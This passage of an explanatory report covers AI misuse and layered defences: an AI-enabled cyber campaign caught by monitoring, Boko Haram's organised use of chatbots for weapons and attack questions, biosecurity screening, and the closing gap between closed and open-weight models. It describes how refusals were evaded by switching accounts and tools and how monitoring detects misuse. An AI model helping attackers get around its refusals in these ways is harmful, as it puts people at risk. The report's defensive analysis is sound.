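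Monitoring eventually detected the attack through its sustained activity, which tests of single requests could not have revealed. At its peak, the attack ran at several operations per second, far faster than any person could work. Anthropic spent the next ten days after detection mapping the campaign, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations. It has since added the pattern of activity to its security controls. The company continues to find misuse. For its September 2026 report, one public catalogue lists 37 labels like the one Anthropic gave this group.

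### Boko Haram's use of several AI tools

In July 2026 the University of Cambridge published Antonia Juelich's study of how Boko Haram, a jihadist insurgency in Nigeria, uses AI. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that she held 57 interviews with 27 former members. They named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, and said that both main factions had created special units to ask these tools commanders' questions about subjects including weapons, explosives, tactics and what had gone wrong in past attacks. Outside trainers, some of them linked to Islamic State, provided laptops, accounts and coaching.

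Former members tried to get around refusals by asking their trainers for help or moving to another account. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports that they also switched between tools.

The interviews are good evidence that both factions used AI in an organised way, but weaker evidence that it made them more dangerous. Premium Times' *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs* notes that the study contains no platform records or forensic evidence and that many of its claims could not be independently verified. Juelich cautions that she cannot determine whether AI measurably improved the group's capabilities. Former members believed that it had, citing stronger explosives and better-coordinated attacks. Other projects went badly. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that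 one faction used AI to learn how to jump trenches on motorcycles, and that 18 fighters died in training while eight made the jump.

The group's use of AI remained conventional, although some former members said it had previously considered mass-casualty weapons.

These accounts are hard to connect to particular tests. Chow (2026), in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*, dates the use to 2024 and as late as mid-2025, and developers replaced their models several times in that period. OpenAI had outside experts test GPT-4, including whether it would help with weapons, but the Future of Life Institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. The group could therefore choose between products that had received very different amounts of scrutiny.

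Better red-teaming would have done little about questions on vehicle repair, logistics or motorcycle jumps, because developers cannot refuse such questions without turning away many honest users. It could have done more about questions on explosives and attack planning. Juelich wants developers to test their safeguards against trained groups whose members share methods, switch accounts and return after a refusal. She also wants conflict and terrorism researchers to take part, because technical tests alone cannot capture how armed groups make decisions. Both proposals address behaviour that the former members described. But if only one company had adopted them, the group could have used another company's tool.

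AI companies told the New York Times that their safeguards had improved significantly since 2024, and Juelich did not test the latest ones. ASIS International questions how much they have improved, citing Tech Against Terrorism tests in which models refused only 57% of prompts drawn from real terrorism cases.

### What other layers add

No single safeguard would have been enough in either case. After the open-weight study, Guerra's team at RAND developed a strategy against a pandemic-scale biological attack, under the title *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. It has four parts:

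- managing access to dangerous information, through stronger model safeguards and special access for legitimate users
- keeping attackers from obtaining materials such as DNA
- detecting misuse early through real-time monitoring
- responding quickly to an attack and identifying who was responsible, partly to deter others.

Monitoring can catch methods of misuse that no tester thought of, if the model runs on the developer's servers. Expert findings help developers decide what to watch for, as the NNSA's findings did for Anthropic's nuclear classifier.

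Experts can also help decide which abilities should be limited to verified users. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on biological tasks, sorts abilities by the protection they need. It recommends restricting help with evading DNA screening for everyone, while verified users might have tiered access to help with designing DNA fragments and controlling laboratory robots. This is more useful to developers than a single score for biological risk, which could lead them to block too much or too little.

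Companies that make DNA to order compare each order with lists of dangerous sequences, and may also check the customer. Because this DNA synthesis screening takes place outside the AI model, it can stop someone who used an open-weight model with no safeguards, if the project depends on ordered DNA. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that fixed lists will be inadequate if AI can design novel organisms, a capability it considers well beyond current systems.

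Red-teaming can also improve this layer. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a Microsoft team found a way past such biosecurity protections and fixed the weakness. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) recommends screening metadata and audit logs before synthesis, which could reveal more about an order than the sequence alone.

Computer intrusion has no comparable checkpoint, because an attacker doesn't need to order anything from a supplier. Defenders rely more on monitoring, secure networks and a fast response. When they respond to an incident, investigators also learn which tasks attackers requested and which alarms came too late, and they can use this evidence in the next test. Anthropic could turn the 2025 campaign into a scenario for outside red-teamers, with simulated targets and the same division of work.

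### Why raising the cost still matters

A safeguard that experts can break may still stop most other people. Digital Watch's *Cybercrime communities face skills gap despite rise of AI tools* describes a study of more than 100 million posts from underground forums, which found that cybercriminals were trying AI but that most lacked the technical skills and resources to use it effectively. These people may well give up if a jailbreak takes an expert seven hours instead of ten minutes. Even Boko Haram, an organised group with money, needed trainers, paid subscriptions and repeated help.

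Red-teaming helps here by showing developers which easy attacks to block. Attackers who need more time also give monitoring more chances to detect them. Guerra thinks model safeguards might stop a lone actor but would not, by themselves, slow a sophisticated state with a biological weapons programme. Against a state, she puts more hope in early detection and in identifying the culprit. In August she told Axios (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026) that AI had not yet crossed most dangerous thresholds in biology, so there is still some time to build these defences.

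Making a closed model harder to break has limited benefit because attackers can choose whichever model is easiest to misuse. If breaking a closed model takes 100 hours and stripping the safeguards from an equally useful open one takes 20, an attacker still needs only 20 hours after the closed model becomes twice as hard to break. Stronger safeguards on the closed model help only while it can do something that open models can't.

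The lag between closed and open-weight models is getting shorter on cyber tasks. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) cites UK AISI's estimate that the best open-weight models match closed ones released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months in evaluations between January and September 2025. The estimate for long, multi-stage attacks rests on a handful of cyber ranges. GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026, so if the gap holds, a model with the same cyber skills could become available for anyone to download at some point between January and April 2027. Until then, testing and strengthening Astra's safeguards gives defenders time to use those skills to find and repair weaknesses in their own networks.
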